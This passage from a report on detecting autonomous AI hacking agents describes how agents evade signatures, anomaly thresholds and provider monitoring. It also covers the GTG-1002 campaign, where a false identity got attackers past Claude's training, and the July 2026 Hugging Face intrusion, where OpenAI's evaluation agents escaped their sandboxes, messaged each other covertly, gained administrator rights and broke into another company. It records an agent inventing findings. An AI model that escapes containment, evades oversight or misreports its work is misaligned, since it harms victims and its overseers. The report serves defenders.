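An accident in another laboratory shows what happens when a product acts on such evidence. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) studied how well AI agents could configure Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used security product. They tested each configuration by attacking an eight-machine network with NodeZero, a commercial program that runs penetration tests without a human operator. In several consecutive early trials, NodeZero achieved almost nothing.

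This happened because alerts from previous attacks had accumulated in Microsoft's system, which now rated the machines as high risk. The system automatically locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's attempts to steal login details or move to other machines. To get an attack they could measure, Prinos and Brush had to clear the old alerts and undo the isolation before every run.

The defence did better here than in Zero Energy, where endpoint protection was also running and the agents won every time. But the attackers were very different, and the system was already on alert because of NodeZero's earlier runs. A new intruder would not have that history, but an agent that spends 15 hours trying one thing after another might trigger enough alerts to have the same effect, if the product connects them and has permission to act on them.

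Giving the software permission to isolate machines on its own is the difficult part. In a laboratory with no employees, wrongly isolating a machine disrupts nobody's work. At the furniture company, the same mistake could lock out the bookkeeper on payday. A company that fears such mistakes may set the product to raise alerts and wait for a person, which gives the attacker more time.

### Live networks and human defenders

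The best-known live test compared ARTEMIS with ten professional penetration testers on a university network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the network had about 8,000 machines and that ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten professionals. This is strong evidence that an agent can cope with the size and disorder of a real network, which most simulated ranges lack.

The ARTEMIS trial is much weaker evidence about human defence, because the university's IT staff approved actions that their systems would otherwise have blocked. Those approvals suggest that the defences had detected at least some of the activity. The trial doesn't show how much ARTEMIS would have achieved if the staff had refused, or whether it would have found a quieter way to continue.

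AISI ran another live test on its own research systems. Several models found and exploited critical flaws that its engineers had not known about, and the most capable models combined several flaws to move between systems and reach data they had no permission to see. AISI has since fixed the flaws. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems the models reported after reading source code were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit. As with ARTEMIS, the owners of the systems had invited the attack to find weaknesses. The test did not measure whether a security team would have noticed an intruder.

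*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research institute RAND, argues that evaluations should include active defenders because agents may soon solve every range that lacks them. RAND also saw one model use the progress another model had made on the same system. If defenders remove the first intruder and think the incident is over, but leave its changes in place, the next agent can start from there and save time and money.

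In the experiments above, the defenders were AI agents, automated security products or staff who had agreed to let the attack continue. A proper test of human defenders would put a security team in charge of a network in ordinary use, without telling them when an attack would begin. It would record when the first alert appeared, when someone understood it, when the team contained the agent and what the agent had taken by then. The researchers would also need to run the same agent for the same length of time without a security team.

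Such a trial would be expensive. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its attacks when unopposed and 50% against a security team. The researchers would need about 20 runs with the team and 20 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If each opposed run took 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the team would have to be on duty for more than 300 hours.

Human defenders also learn from the first attack, so by the tenth run they would recognize this agent's activity and respond faster than a real company would. To avoid this, researchers would need a new team for every run, whereas they can erase an AI defender's memory after each one.

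## The traces an agent leaves in a network and the odds of catching them

An agent that attacks a network for several days may take thousands of actions, and most of them leave a record. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over roughly four days, according to Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software. That averages about three a minute. These records help defenders only if some of them trigger an alert and someone acts on it before the attacker finishes.

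### What an agent leaves behind

Human intruders can leave many of the same traces as agents, such as scans for services, failed logins, unusual account use and servers contacting new addresses. Other traces come from the way agents work. An agent may repeat a finished step if compaction has removed the record of it, and several copies working in parallel may each carry out the same step. At Hugging Face, the agents sometimes repeated actions that had already succeeded, or followed a skilled exploit with a malformed command.

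| Trace | Why an agent leaves it | Harmless activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of scans and failed attempts | Each attempt costs the agent very little | The company's own vulnerability scanner |
| Odd use of an account | The agent tries a stolen password wherever it might work | An employee covering for a colleague |
| New outbound connections | The agent fetches tools, receives instructions or sends data out | A software update |
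| A fast, regular pace at all hours | The agent pauses only while the model responds | A scheduled backup |
| Repeats of successful steps | The agent lost context, or two copies did the same job | An automatic retry after a network fault |
| Skilled commands mixed with broken ones | The model's mistakes don't match its skill | An administrator's typing errors |
| Text that reveals the goal | The agent puts words from its task into searches | A security exercise |

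Repetition, broken commands and revealing text can help an investigator recognise an agent, but they are poor grounds for automatic blocking. Elastic recommends using them as context for other alerts. The pace of activity can also indicate how much a person is involved. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that pauses at decision points may mean somebody is reviewing the agent's output, although an operator could add pauses to disguise a fully autonomous agent.

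The names of the programs an agent runs are less informative. In the simulated company networks that Liu and colleagues built, agents relied mainly on curl and Python, which administrators run every day, and used specialised attack tools more selectively.

### Signatures, baselines and combined signals

An adaptive agent weakens signature-based detection more than other methods, because it can easily change the traces that signatures match. Malware that alters its own code is decades old, but writing it used to take specialist skill. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program that Google documented in 2025. It contained instructions for a language model to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour. In tests by Liu and colleagues, when antivirus software removed an agent's webshell, the agent could alter the script and quickly regain its foothold.

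A rule that detects the result of an attack is harder to avoid. The furniture company's rule fires when the shop software starts a command program, whatever the exploit looks like. Elastic recommends similar rules to detect the theft of login details, their later use, and connections to unusual addresses. Elastic sells such rules, and it chose these from public accounts of the intrusion. It does not claim that they would catch everything the agent tried, or an agent built to evade them.

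Anomaly models can detect new kinds of attack, but an agent can try to evade them by keeping each action below the alert threshold. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that defenders learn to recognize human intruders by their habits, while an agent can keep varying its methods. It may also blend in with the AI agents that companies use to run their own systems.

The attacker's goal limits how closely an agent can keep to normal activity. The furniture company's bookkeeper reads about 50 customer records on a working day. At that rate, an agent would need 800 working days, more than three years, to copy all 40,000. An agent that needed only one customer's address could take it without departing from the baseline. A newly arrived agent also doesn't know what is normal, and exploring to find out may look unusual.

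The third method combines signals that are each too weak to justify an alert. Suppose each of three warning signs appears on an ordinary machine on one day in 100. If they are independent, all three appear together by chance on one day in a million. In practice they will coincide more often, because one harmless cause, such as a night of maintenance, can produce all three.

An agent can weaken correlation by spreading its work across machines and accounts so that the records seem unrelated. At Hugging Face, the agents worked from many short-lived environments and moved their command channel between ordinary public services. Elastic considers rules that look for a sequence of events easier to evade than rules for a single clear outcome. Still, an adaptive agent probably weakens correlation less than it weakens signatures, since it would have to suppress or separate many different signs at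 once. Correlation also requires complete records in one place, which a small company is unlikely to have.

### The chance of at least one useful alert

Let *q* be the chance that one action raises an alert that someone acts on. If the actions are independent, an intruder who takes *n* of them has a 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ chance of raising at least one such alert. With *q* at 1 in 10,000 and the 17,600 actions from Hugging Face, that chance is about 83%.

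| Chance per action | 500 actions | 17,600 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | Over 99.9% |

These values of *q* are illustrations, and the real value surely differs between networks and kinds of action. The table still shows why a noisy agent takes a larger risk than a careful person who needs only 500 actions to reach the same data.

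The 83% figure can be far too high, because one gap in monitoring can hide many of the intruder's actions. Suppose that in half of all networks *q* is 2 in 10,000, while in the other half the intruder stays on machines that nobody monitors. The average *q* is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a useful alert is 97% in the monitored networks and zero in the others, or about 49% overall.

Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose the 17,600 actions are 176 different actions repeated 100 times each, and a rule that misses an action once misses it every time. The defenders then have only 176 independent chances, and the probability of a useful alert falls below 2%.

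People's decisions are not independent either. The furniture company's analyst had seen the same rule fire eleven times that month, so closing the twelfth alert was almost automatic. But alerts can also reinforce one another, as when repeated test attacks led Microsoft's security product to isolate machines. The formula's estimate could therefore be too high or too low, though unmonitored machines are a strong reason to treat 83% as optimistic for this value of *q*.

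It also values an alert on the last action as much as one on the first. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a useful alert reaches 50% only after about 6,900 actions, which would take 38 hours at the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion.

### The race between discovery and theft

Detection prevents a loss only if discovery and response together take less time than the attacker needs. At the furniture company, more than six and a half hours passed between the alert on the bookkeeper's account and agreement that it was an intrusion. With the same delay, the alert would have had to come by 20:35 on Wednesday for the intrusion to be recognized before the theft, and earlier still to leave time to contain it.

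Security firms publish figures from their own cases on the speed of both attackers and defenders. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. It averaged 29 minutes in criminal intrusions in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite data from Palo Alto Networks, another security company, in which the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 copied data out four times as fast as a year earlier.

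Kutscher gives a global median dwell time, the time before an intrusion is discovered, of 14 days for 2025, nearly 700 times the average breakout time. Mandiant (2026) links the recent rise in that median to intruders who hid for longer. The dwell and breakout figures are only roughly comparable, because the firms have different clients and one reports a median and the other an average. Both sets of figures include intrusions by people, and neither shows how quickly defenders discover agents.

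*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) gives a simple model of whether an attacker finishes before being caught. It assumes that defenders discover an intruder at a constant rate, so the chance that the intruder is still undiscovered shrinks by the same fraction every hour. If defenders contain half of all intrusions within *h* hours, an attacker who needs *t* hours finishes first with probability 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

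The next table compares an attacker who takes 29 minutes to reach a second machine with one who takes 15.4 hours for a whole operation. The 15.4 hours is GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, a hardened network that nobody was defending.

| Time to contain half of intrusions | Attacker who needs 29 minutes | Attacker who needs 15.4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 99.9% finish first | 97% finish first |
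| 24 hours | 99% | 64% |
| 4 hours | 92% | 7% |
| 1 hour | 72% | Less than 0.01% |

Few defenders could reliably stop an intruder from reaching a second machine within half an hour. A team that contains intrusions in a few hours could still stop most agents before they complete an operation like the one on Zero Energy, but a team that takes as long as Mandiant's median victim would almost always be too late.

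In Lohn's model, speeding up attack and defence by the same factor leaves the odds of a single attack unchanged, but faster attackers can make more attempts in the same period. AI can't speed up every step. An attacker may have to wait for an employee to answer a deceptive message, and a network connection limits how fast data can leave. Defenders can also slow an attacker deliberately. If the furniture company's database let each account read only 1,000 records an hour, copying 40,000 through one account would take 40 hours.

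Attackers often slow down to avoid alerts, but an agent that does so gives defenders more time to notice the traces it has already left.

### Whether agents are harder to catch

*Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, by Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues, summarises a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They expect agents' attacks to be "far more challenging for defenders to detect". The full report argues that agents will vary their behaviour, divide operations among several AI providers and attack many organisations at once. Security teams now save their closest attention for the few sophisticated attacks, which they could not do if every attack were sophisticated.

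This is a forecast based on how agents work and on early examples such as PROMPTFLUX. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that almost nothing is known about agents' signatures and behaviour.

Direct observations so far mostly show noisy agents, including those Liu and colleagues tested. The agents at Hugging Face left encryption keys and other evidence behind, and in Irregular's tests GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than its predecessor.

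Current evidence may make agents seem easier to detect than they are. Most tests don't penalise agents for triggering alerts, so they provide little evidence of how quietly an agent could work if its operator asked it to. Researchers also learn about real attacks mainly when someone discovers them, so they may miss attacks by quiet agents.

The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than the institute's. Agents can evade signature-based detection more easily than most human attackers can, but they tend to leave more traces that other methods can find. Their speed may help them more than stealth does, since an agent that sets off an alert can still finish before anyone reads it. A direct test would send human intruders and agents into the same monitored network with the same goal, then compare how many of each the defenders stopped in time.

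### How much a small gain in detection is worth

The institute argues for putting detection first partly on the grounds that even modest improvements could sharply reduce attackers' success. This claim comes from Lohn's paper, which presents a mathematical model and contains no measurements of real attacks.

In the part of the model that covers attackers who learn, each defence holds until the attacker finds a way past it, and then stays broken for that attacker. Every failed attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice the attacker. If they do, they remove the attacker and repair all the broken defences.

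In Lohn's example, a network has 15 defences and each attempt on one has a 5% chance of success. The attacker therefore fails 19 times on average at each defence, or 285 times in all. If defenders notice 5% of attempts, the chance of avoiding notice every time is 0.95²⁸⁵, about one in 2.2 million. With 100,000 such attackers, the chance that at least one gets through unnoticed is a little under 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% cuts that chance to about one in 100 million.

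The same sensitivity hurts defenders if agents become stealthier. If the detection rate halved to 2.5%, a single attacker's chance of success would rise to about one in 1,400. Around 70 of 100,000 attackers would then succeed, so a breach would be practically certain.

| Attempts that defenders notice | One attacker's chance of success | Chance that at least one of 100,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
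| 2.5% | 1 in 1,400 | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 1 in 2.2 million | Just under 5% |
| 10% | 1 in 11 trillion | About 1 in 100 million |

Such extreme odds depend on each attempt being equally and independently likely to be noticed. If one attacker in 1,000 found a route that nobody monitored, 100 of the 100,000 would get through, however good detection became elsewhere. A company could therefore benefit more from monitoring a neglected router than from doubling the detection rate on machines it already watches.

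Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because a defender might be listening. One operator running thousands of copies of an agent has much less reason to keep them from sharing. The model also ignores that changing a password in response to one attacker makes the old password useless to all the others, so it underestimates defenders' chances. The model supports the view that repeated chances to detect an intruder are valuable, but its percentages don't predict how many real attacks would succeed.

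### Decoys for agents

A honeypot is a fake server, database or password that no legitimate user needs, so hostile use of it is much easier to tell from normal work. Honeypots on the open internet mainly record what attackers are trying, while those inside a company's network can reveal someone who has already broken in.

Decoys are particularly good at catching intruders who try everything. If a company places 5 decoys among 15 real machines, an intruder who tries 4 of the 20 at random has a 72% chance of touching at least one decoy, and one who tries 10 has a 98% chance. A careful intruder would choose machines on better evidence and be less likely to touch a decoy, unless the decoys looked especially valuable.

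A honeypot can also test whether its visitor is an AI agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe how Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, modified an existing decoy for remote logins to do this. The group added instructions to the text that visitors receive, asking for a command that a person would have no reason to run and that a conventional attack program would not understand. It also measured response times, because language models answer faster than people type.

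By early 2026 the project had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. It identified 14 possible agents, about one in 1.5 million attempts, and confirmed three of them by both tests. That suggests fully autonomous agents were still rare in this kind of traffic. But the decoy mostly attracted indiscriminate scanning of low-value targets, and it could miss agents that ignored the instructions or answered slowly. The count also predates most of the real cases of 2026.

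The best figure on detection inside networks comes from human testers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which all 120 professional testers who explored a network with honeypots interacted with them, even when researchers had warned them about the decoys. Liu and colleagues found that agents also triggered honeypots repeatedly, but a comparable rate would require counting how many runs touched one and how early.

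Agents may learn to recognise decoys, and a decoy that is too easy to break into can arouse suspicion. Attackers can also use a decoy to mislead its owner. In a case that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, attackers fed the addresses of legitimate security companies into research honeypots, and other defenders then blocked those companies. An intruder can also use a poorly isolated honeypot to reach real machines.

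Companies could also use decoys to monitor their own AI agents. An AI developer might leave a file that resembles a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where no agent has a reason to open it. If an agent opened the file, the alert would show that it had gone beyond its task, whether or not an outsider had hijacked it.

### Identifiers for legitimate agents

An agent identifier is a lasting digital credential that an agent presents to the services it uses. It comes with information about who runs the agent and what the agent is allowed to do, and services can check a registry to see whether the credential is valid.

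Mittelsteadt and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital's agent that submits insurance claims. A malicious prompt hijacks the agent, which starts asking the insurer for a patient's old records. The insurer can see from the credential that the agent has permission only to submit claims, so it blocks the agent and calls the hospital. It can also warn other organisations about that particular agent.

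The identifier is much less useful against an attacker who runs a model privately, because the attacker's agent usually won't carry one. A missing identifier becomes suspicious only when most legitimate agents have one. Suppose a service receives 1,000 agents a day, including 10 hostile ones without identifiers. If half of the legitimate agents carry identifiers, hostile agents make up 2% of those without one. If 95% of the legitimate agents do, the share rises to 17%, which would be a reasonable basis for closer checks.

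Attackers could steal credentials or change them often, and an agent that works through an ordinary web browser can look like a person. Some legitimate agents already do this. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which 6 of 30 agents imitated human web traffic, for instance by presenting themselves as the Chrome browser. The companies developing identifiers also have not agreed on a standard, so a service may be unable to read some credentials it receives.

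The institute nevertheless recommends starting with critical infrastructure, particularly finance and healthcare, where regulators could require identifiers. Its report gives no measured detection rate for agents with identifiers. Researchers could run a trial in which they hijack some of the agents that use a hospital's or bank's systems and compare how quickly security staff notice with and without identifiers.

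## What the provider of the model can see

An agent that runs on a commercial model leaves a record with the model's provider, even if the agent has no identifier. That record includes steps that the victim's monitoring misses.

### What reaches the provider

Besides the instructions, tool calls and results, the provider can see how often each account makes requests. It also holds registration and payment details that can link accounts.

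The provider can tell from the rate of requests alone that nobody is typing them by hand. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Claude carried out several operations per second at peak times, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The amount of data going into the model also differed greatly from the amount of text coming out, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen data, not writing explanations for a person to read.

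A provider can sometimes see an attack before there is a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that used Claude to search a major security product for zero-days. The group worked in its own laboratory, so no target's telemetry could have recorded the search. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes another case, in which a China-linked espionage group used Google's Gemini to design an attack framework. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets, and the activity never went beyond attempts to build the framework.

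The provider can no longer see an operation once the attackers stop using its model. The GTG-1002 group appears to have handed its access to other teams after the first intrusions, and anything those teams did without Claude left no record at Anthropic. The provider also can't assume that the model's reports are accurate. If an agent wrongly reports that a password works, the false claim appears in the provider's logs too, and the provider may be able to catch the error only by checking with the victim.

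### From a flag to a ban

Detection usually begins with a classifier, a program that scores text for signs of misuse. Anthropic also uses probes, which check the model's internal activity for such signs. People can't read every flagged conversation, so it helps to group related accounts first.

Suppose 100,000 accounts do security work in a week and 20 of them belong to attackers. A classifier that flags 90% of the attackers' accounts and 1% of the rest would flag 18 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. Suppose also that 15 of the 18 attackers' accounts, but only 5% of the flagged innocent ones, share a payment card or server address with another flagged account. Investigators who start with the linked accounts would have about 65 to examine instead of 1,018, and nearly a quarter of those would be hostile, but they would get to the three attackers without such links later.

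Some evidence about who is behind an account comes from outside the provider. OpenAI (2025) connected a cluster of ChatGPT accounts with publicly known hacking groups, partly because someone had registered an account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. In another case, described in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals.

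An investigator then reviews the activity and tries to find out whether the user had permission to attack the target. If the user did not, the provider bans the accounts. A quick ban stops the activity but can warn the attackers before the provider has found their other accounts. The targets' names or addresses usually appear in the requests, so the provider can often work out whom to notify. It can also use the case to improve its classifiers.

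Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, an average of 16 a week. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigation. Such safeguards can also stop legitimate work, and during the Hugging Face intrusion they blocked people responding to the attack.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

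The operators chose the targets and gave them to a framework built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Claude then scanned several targets at once and kept separate notes on each, so work could resume days later without anyone having to reconstruct what had been done. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for security testers.

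Anthropic gives two examples of how Claude and the operators divided the work.

| Task | Claude's work | The operators' work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw, breaking in and looking around | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes to review the findings and approve the exploit |
| Taking data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes to review the findings and approve what to take |

Claude also needed operators' approval to move through a network with stolen login details or to access particularly sensitive systems. Within those limits, it tested the login details and worked out what each one gave access to. In the database example, it created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value before an operator reviewed them. Much of the theft had therefore already happened by the time an operator gave final approval on which data to keep or pursue.

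Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It based the estimate of Claude's share on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but did not explain the calculation. In the two examples, people account for between 1% and 14% of the combined working time. Anthropic's figure for people may be higher because it includes choosing targets and checking results, or because it measures something other than time.

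Claude overstated or invented some of its findings, so they had to be checked. Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, although the victims included high-value targets.

Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The attackers' cover story had worked long enough to get the campaign under way, but Anthropic gives no start date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the attackers went unnoticed. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic's investigators traced the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as they found them, using Claude to analyse the large amount of data. Anthropic also notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities, improved its cyber classifiers and began developing earlier warning systems.

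### How much outsiders can check

The main criticism of Anthropic's report is that it gives outsiders very little to verify. It names no victims, shows no evidence for attributing the campaign to China, and includes no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses or file fingerprints, that other companies could look for in their own records. Irregular treats the case as the first documented campaign of its kind, but its analysis relies on Anthropic's account, and Irregular works with AI developers.

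Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story. The report argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence, and it urges security teams to adopt AI. But it also includes details that reflect badly on the product, such as how easily the attackers got past Claude's training by using a false identity. There are also good reasons to keep victims' names confidential, and Anthropic shared information privately with some victims, authorities and industry partners.

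The missing indicators are harder to justify. They might have been of limited use, because the attackers relied on common tools, but even a few server addresses would have let other companies search for the same intruders. Anthropic's September 2026 report does include indicators for most of its cyber cases. These can help confirm that an attacker used a particular server, but only the provider's logs can show how much of the work a model did, and an independent check of that would require access to them.

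### What providers have reported since

The September 2026 report describes six cyber actors whom Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It ranks three of them as the most autonomous. Their agents worked on several victims in parallel for hours or days, scanning systems, breaking in and stealing data.

GTG-50014 is a set of suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. In one theft, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, trying unsuccessfully to reach an unreleased Claude model. GTG-50029 was one French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14 of them.

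The other three used less autonomy or used it for narrower jobs. A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, used agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, but a person made each targeting decision. GTG-10007 ran thirteen agents on a schedule to collect mostly public documents. GTG-50021 sold fake access to Claude and stole its customers' login details.

These cases don't show how common autonomous attacks are, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones. People selected the targets and reviewed the results even in the most autonomous operations. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious breaches, so greater autonomy did not always mean greater harm.

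In early September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. In November it reported exploit_agent. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee described it as the first example Google had identified of models automating everything from finding the flaw to breaking in, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. Google has several sources for finding such cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini, Mandiant's investigations at victim organizations and the group's own research.

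OpenAI's public reports contain much less evidence of autonomy. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) said that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and had not gained new offensive capabilities from OpenAI's models. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) mostly concern scams and covert influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers only influence campaigns.

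According to Anthropic, a July 2026 Microsoft report described how one of the same attackers, GTG-20006, used hotel Wi-Fi systems to steal data and deliver malware. Anthropic's report adds how the group used AI in its wider operations. Neither kind of evidence alone would have been enough to reconstruct the whole campaign.

Together, these reports include six operations in which agents carried out long stretches of an attack without a person directing each step.

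| Operation | What agents did with little or no supervision | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Most of the work between human approvals | Sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection |
| GTG-50014 | Nearly all the work in at least one large theft | Anthropic has not disclosed the first lead |
| GTG-50020 | Tested and exploited web applications | Not disclosed |
| GTG-50029 | Scouted targets and reviewed code through subagents | Not disclosed |
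| Six-hour credential theft | Ran scans, fixed errors and changed network addresses | Mandiant investigated a compromised organisation |
| exploit_agent | Turned published fixes into attacks | Google found an exposed server |

Only one of the six cases is publicly known to have been found through a provider's own detection. Anthropic identified the three other Claude cases, but the first lead could have come from a classifier, a victim or another company. The same report gives more detail about how influence campaigns were found. For example, a tip from an outside investigative group exposed a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. Similar details about the cyber cases would show how well provider monitoring works without outside help.

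The speed of some attacks is also a problem. One ShinyHunters breach went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ten-day investigation can end a long campaign, but stopping a breach that fast would require an automatic block or a very fast human response.

### Requests that look like legitimate work

Attackers and real security testers make similar requests, sometimes with the same software. According to Help Net Security, the FBI warned in November 2026 that attackers had been using ARTEX, an openly available framework for AI-run security tests, since at least August. Their targets included banks, hospitals and government bodies.

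Irregular argues that providers should look at sequences of requests, because a single scan or password test looks harmless. A sequence may show someone finding a weakness, gaining deeper access and collecting data. That pattern would distinguish an attack from ordinary programming, but an authorised test often follows it too. The provider may therefore also need to verify who the customer is and whether the target's owner agreed to the test.

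Irregular also suggests limiting how much high-impact work one account can do and slowing accounts that look suspicious. Either measure would give investigators more time but would also hinder legitimate testers somewhat.

### Several providers, stolen keys and private models

Attackers can split an operation across several providers so that none of them sees enough to detect it. Suppose each provider investigates any account that sends more than 1,000 scanning requests in a day. An attacker who needs 1,800 could send 600 to each of three providers and stay below every threshold. Google's September report describes a China-linked group that used a tool to switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex when writing exploits and fixing errors. Providers could detect more of these campaigns by sharing information about suspicious accounts, but they would have to avoid exposing legitimate customers'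 work.

Stolen access keys make an attacker's activity appear to come from a legitimate customer. GTG-50029 ran for a month entirely on stolen keys and rotated among them so that its requests blended with the owners' normal traffic. In a less careful case that Help Net Security describes, a network of hijacked computers made millions of model requests in about 24 hours before someone revoked the stolen credentials. Fraudulent charges in some incidents passed $100,000 in a day. A sudden rise like that is easy to notice, but an attacker who uses a little of each customer's allowance may not change any customer's pattern enough to raise an alert.

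Some attackers run openly published models instead. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, Google described a China-linked group that broke into North American research institutions and set up such models in the victims' cloud systems to avoid blocks on commercial services. The victims or their cloud companies might notice the extra computing, but no AI company would have a record of the requests. exploit_agent could use both commercial and locally run models, so even a ban by every commercial provider might not have stopped it.

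### The cases nobody has counted

The 832 banned accounts can't show what share of attackers Anthropic catches, because nobody knows how many it missed. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or both.

Providers and incident responders could roughly estimate how many AI-run campaigns both have missed by comparing their cases. Suppose a provider knows of 60 campaigns and incident responders independently know of 40, with 12 on both lists. The provider has found 30% of the responders' cases. If it has found the same share of all campaigns, there are about 200 in total. The two lists together contain 88 different campaigns, so about 112 would remain undiscovered.

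That estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a campaign more likely to be on the other. But a noisy campaign is easier for both groups to find, so the overlap would be larger than expected by chance and the true total would probably exceed 200. Responders would also have to recognise which intrusions involved AI, which is difficult when the only evidence is in the victim's network.

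## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and who noticed it when

Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did, although OpenAI was running the attacking agents and had a record of nearly everything they did, including their reasoning. Hugging Face had only the telemetry from its own systems. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until a week after the intrusion ended.

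The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure everything the models could do. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

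The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could install software from a shared internal server running Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. That server could reach the internet to fetch packages, and agents found ways to make it send other requests on their behalf.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July after repairing the package server. An agent had reached an outside website by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest runs covered by METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart then started leaving each other messages in folder names on the server.

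On 9 July the agents took over a testing application on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base. Modal's technology chief said a customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the others.

Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, a malicious dataset made one of these servers return its settings, including login details. At 16:07, an agent ran its first command on a server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

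By the time Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, they had run commands on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. According to Elastic, Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had reached was solutions to security challenges, in five datasets.

### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

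OpenAI had three warnings before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

| Date | What came to light | What OpenAI did | Time until the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | It has described no response | More than six weeks |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep | On-call staff let the evaluation continue | 14 days |
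| 5 July | An outage led responders to a server that agents had taken over | It rebuilt the server and resumed evaluations on 7 July | 6 days |

Agents had been leaving notes for one another on the package server since 12 May, when one asked for a file that its training task needed and its sandbox lacked. On 26 May, other agents used the server to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI saw both behaviours around that time. Because the agents were mostly looking for missing files, their behaviour may have looked like a fault in the tasks rather than a security problem.

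On 26 June, agents used a new flaw in Artifactory to make themselves administrators of the server. An alert the next day reported a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services that respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Two days later, the agents gained the ability to run their own code on the server.

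This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the break-in, because the alert was correct and the responders understood what had caused it, unlike the analyst at the furniture company, who wrongly blamed a backup tool. But the correct explanation may have reassured OpenAI's responders, since people expect port sweeps from agents whose task is to attack something.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server. While restoring it, responders found that the agents had created an account and repositories and added their own programs. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the route to administrator rights and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog.

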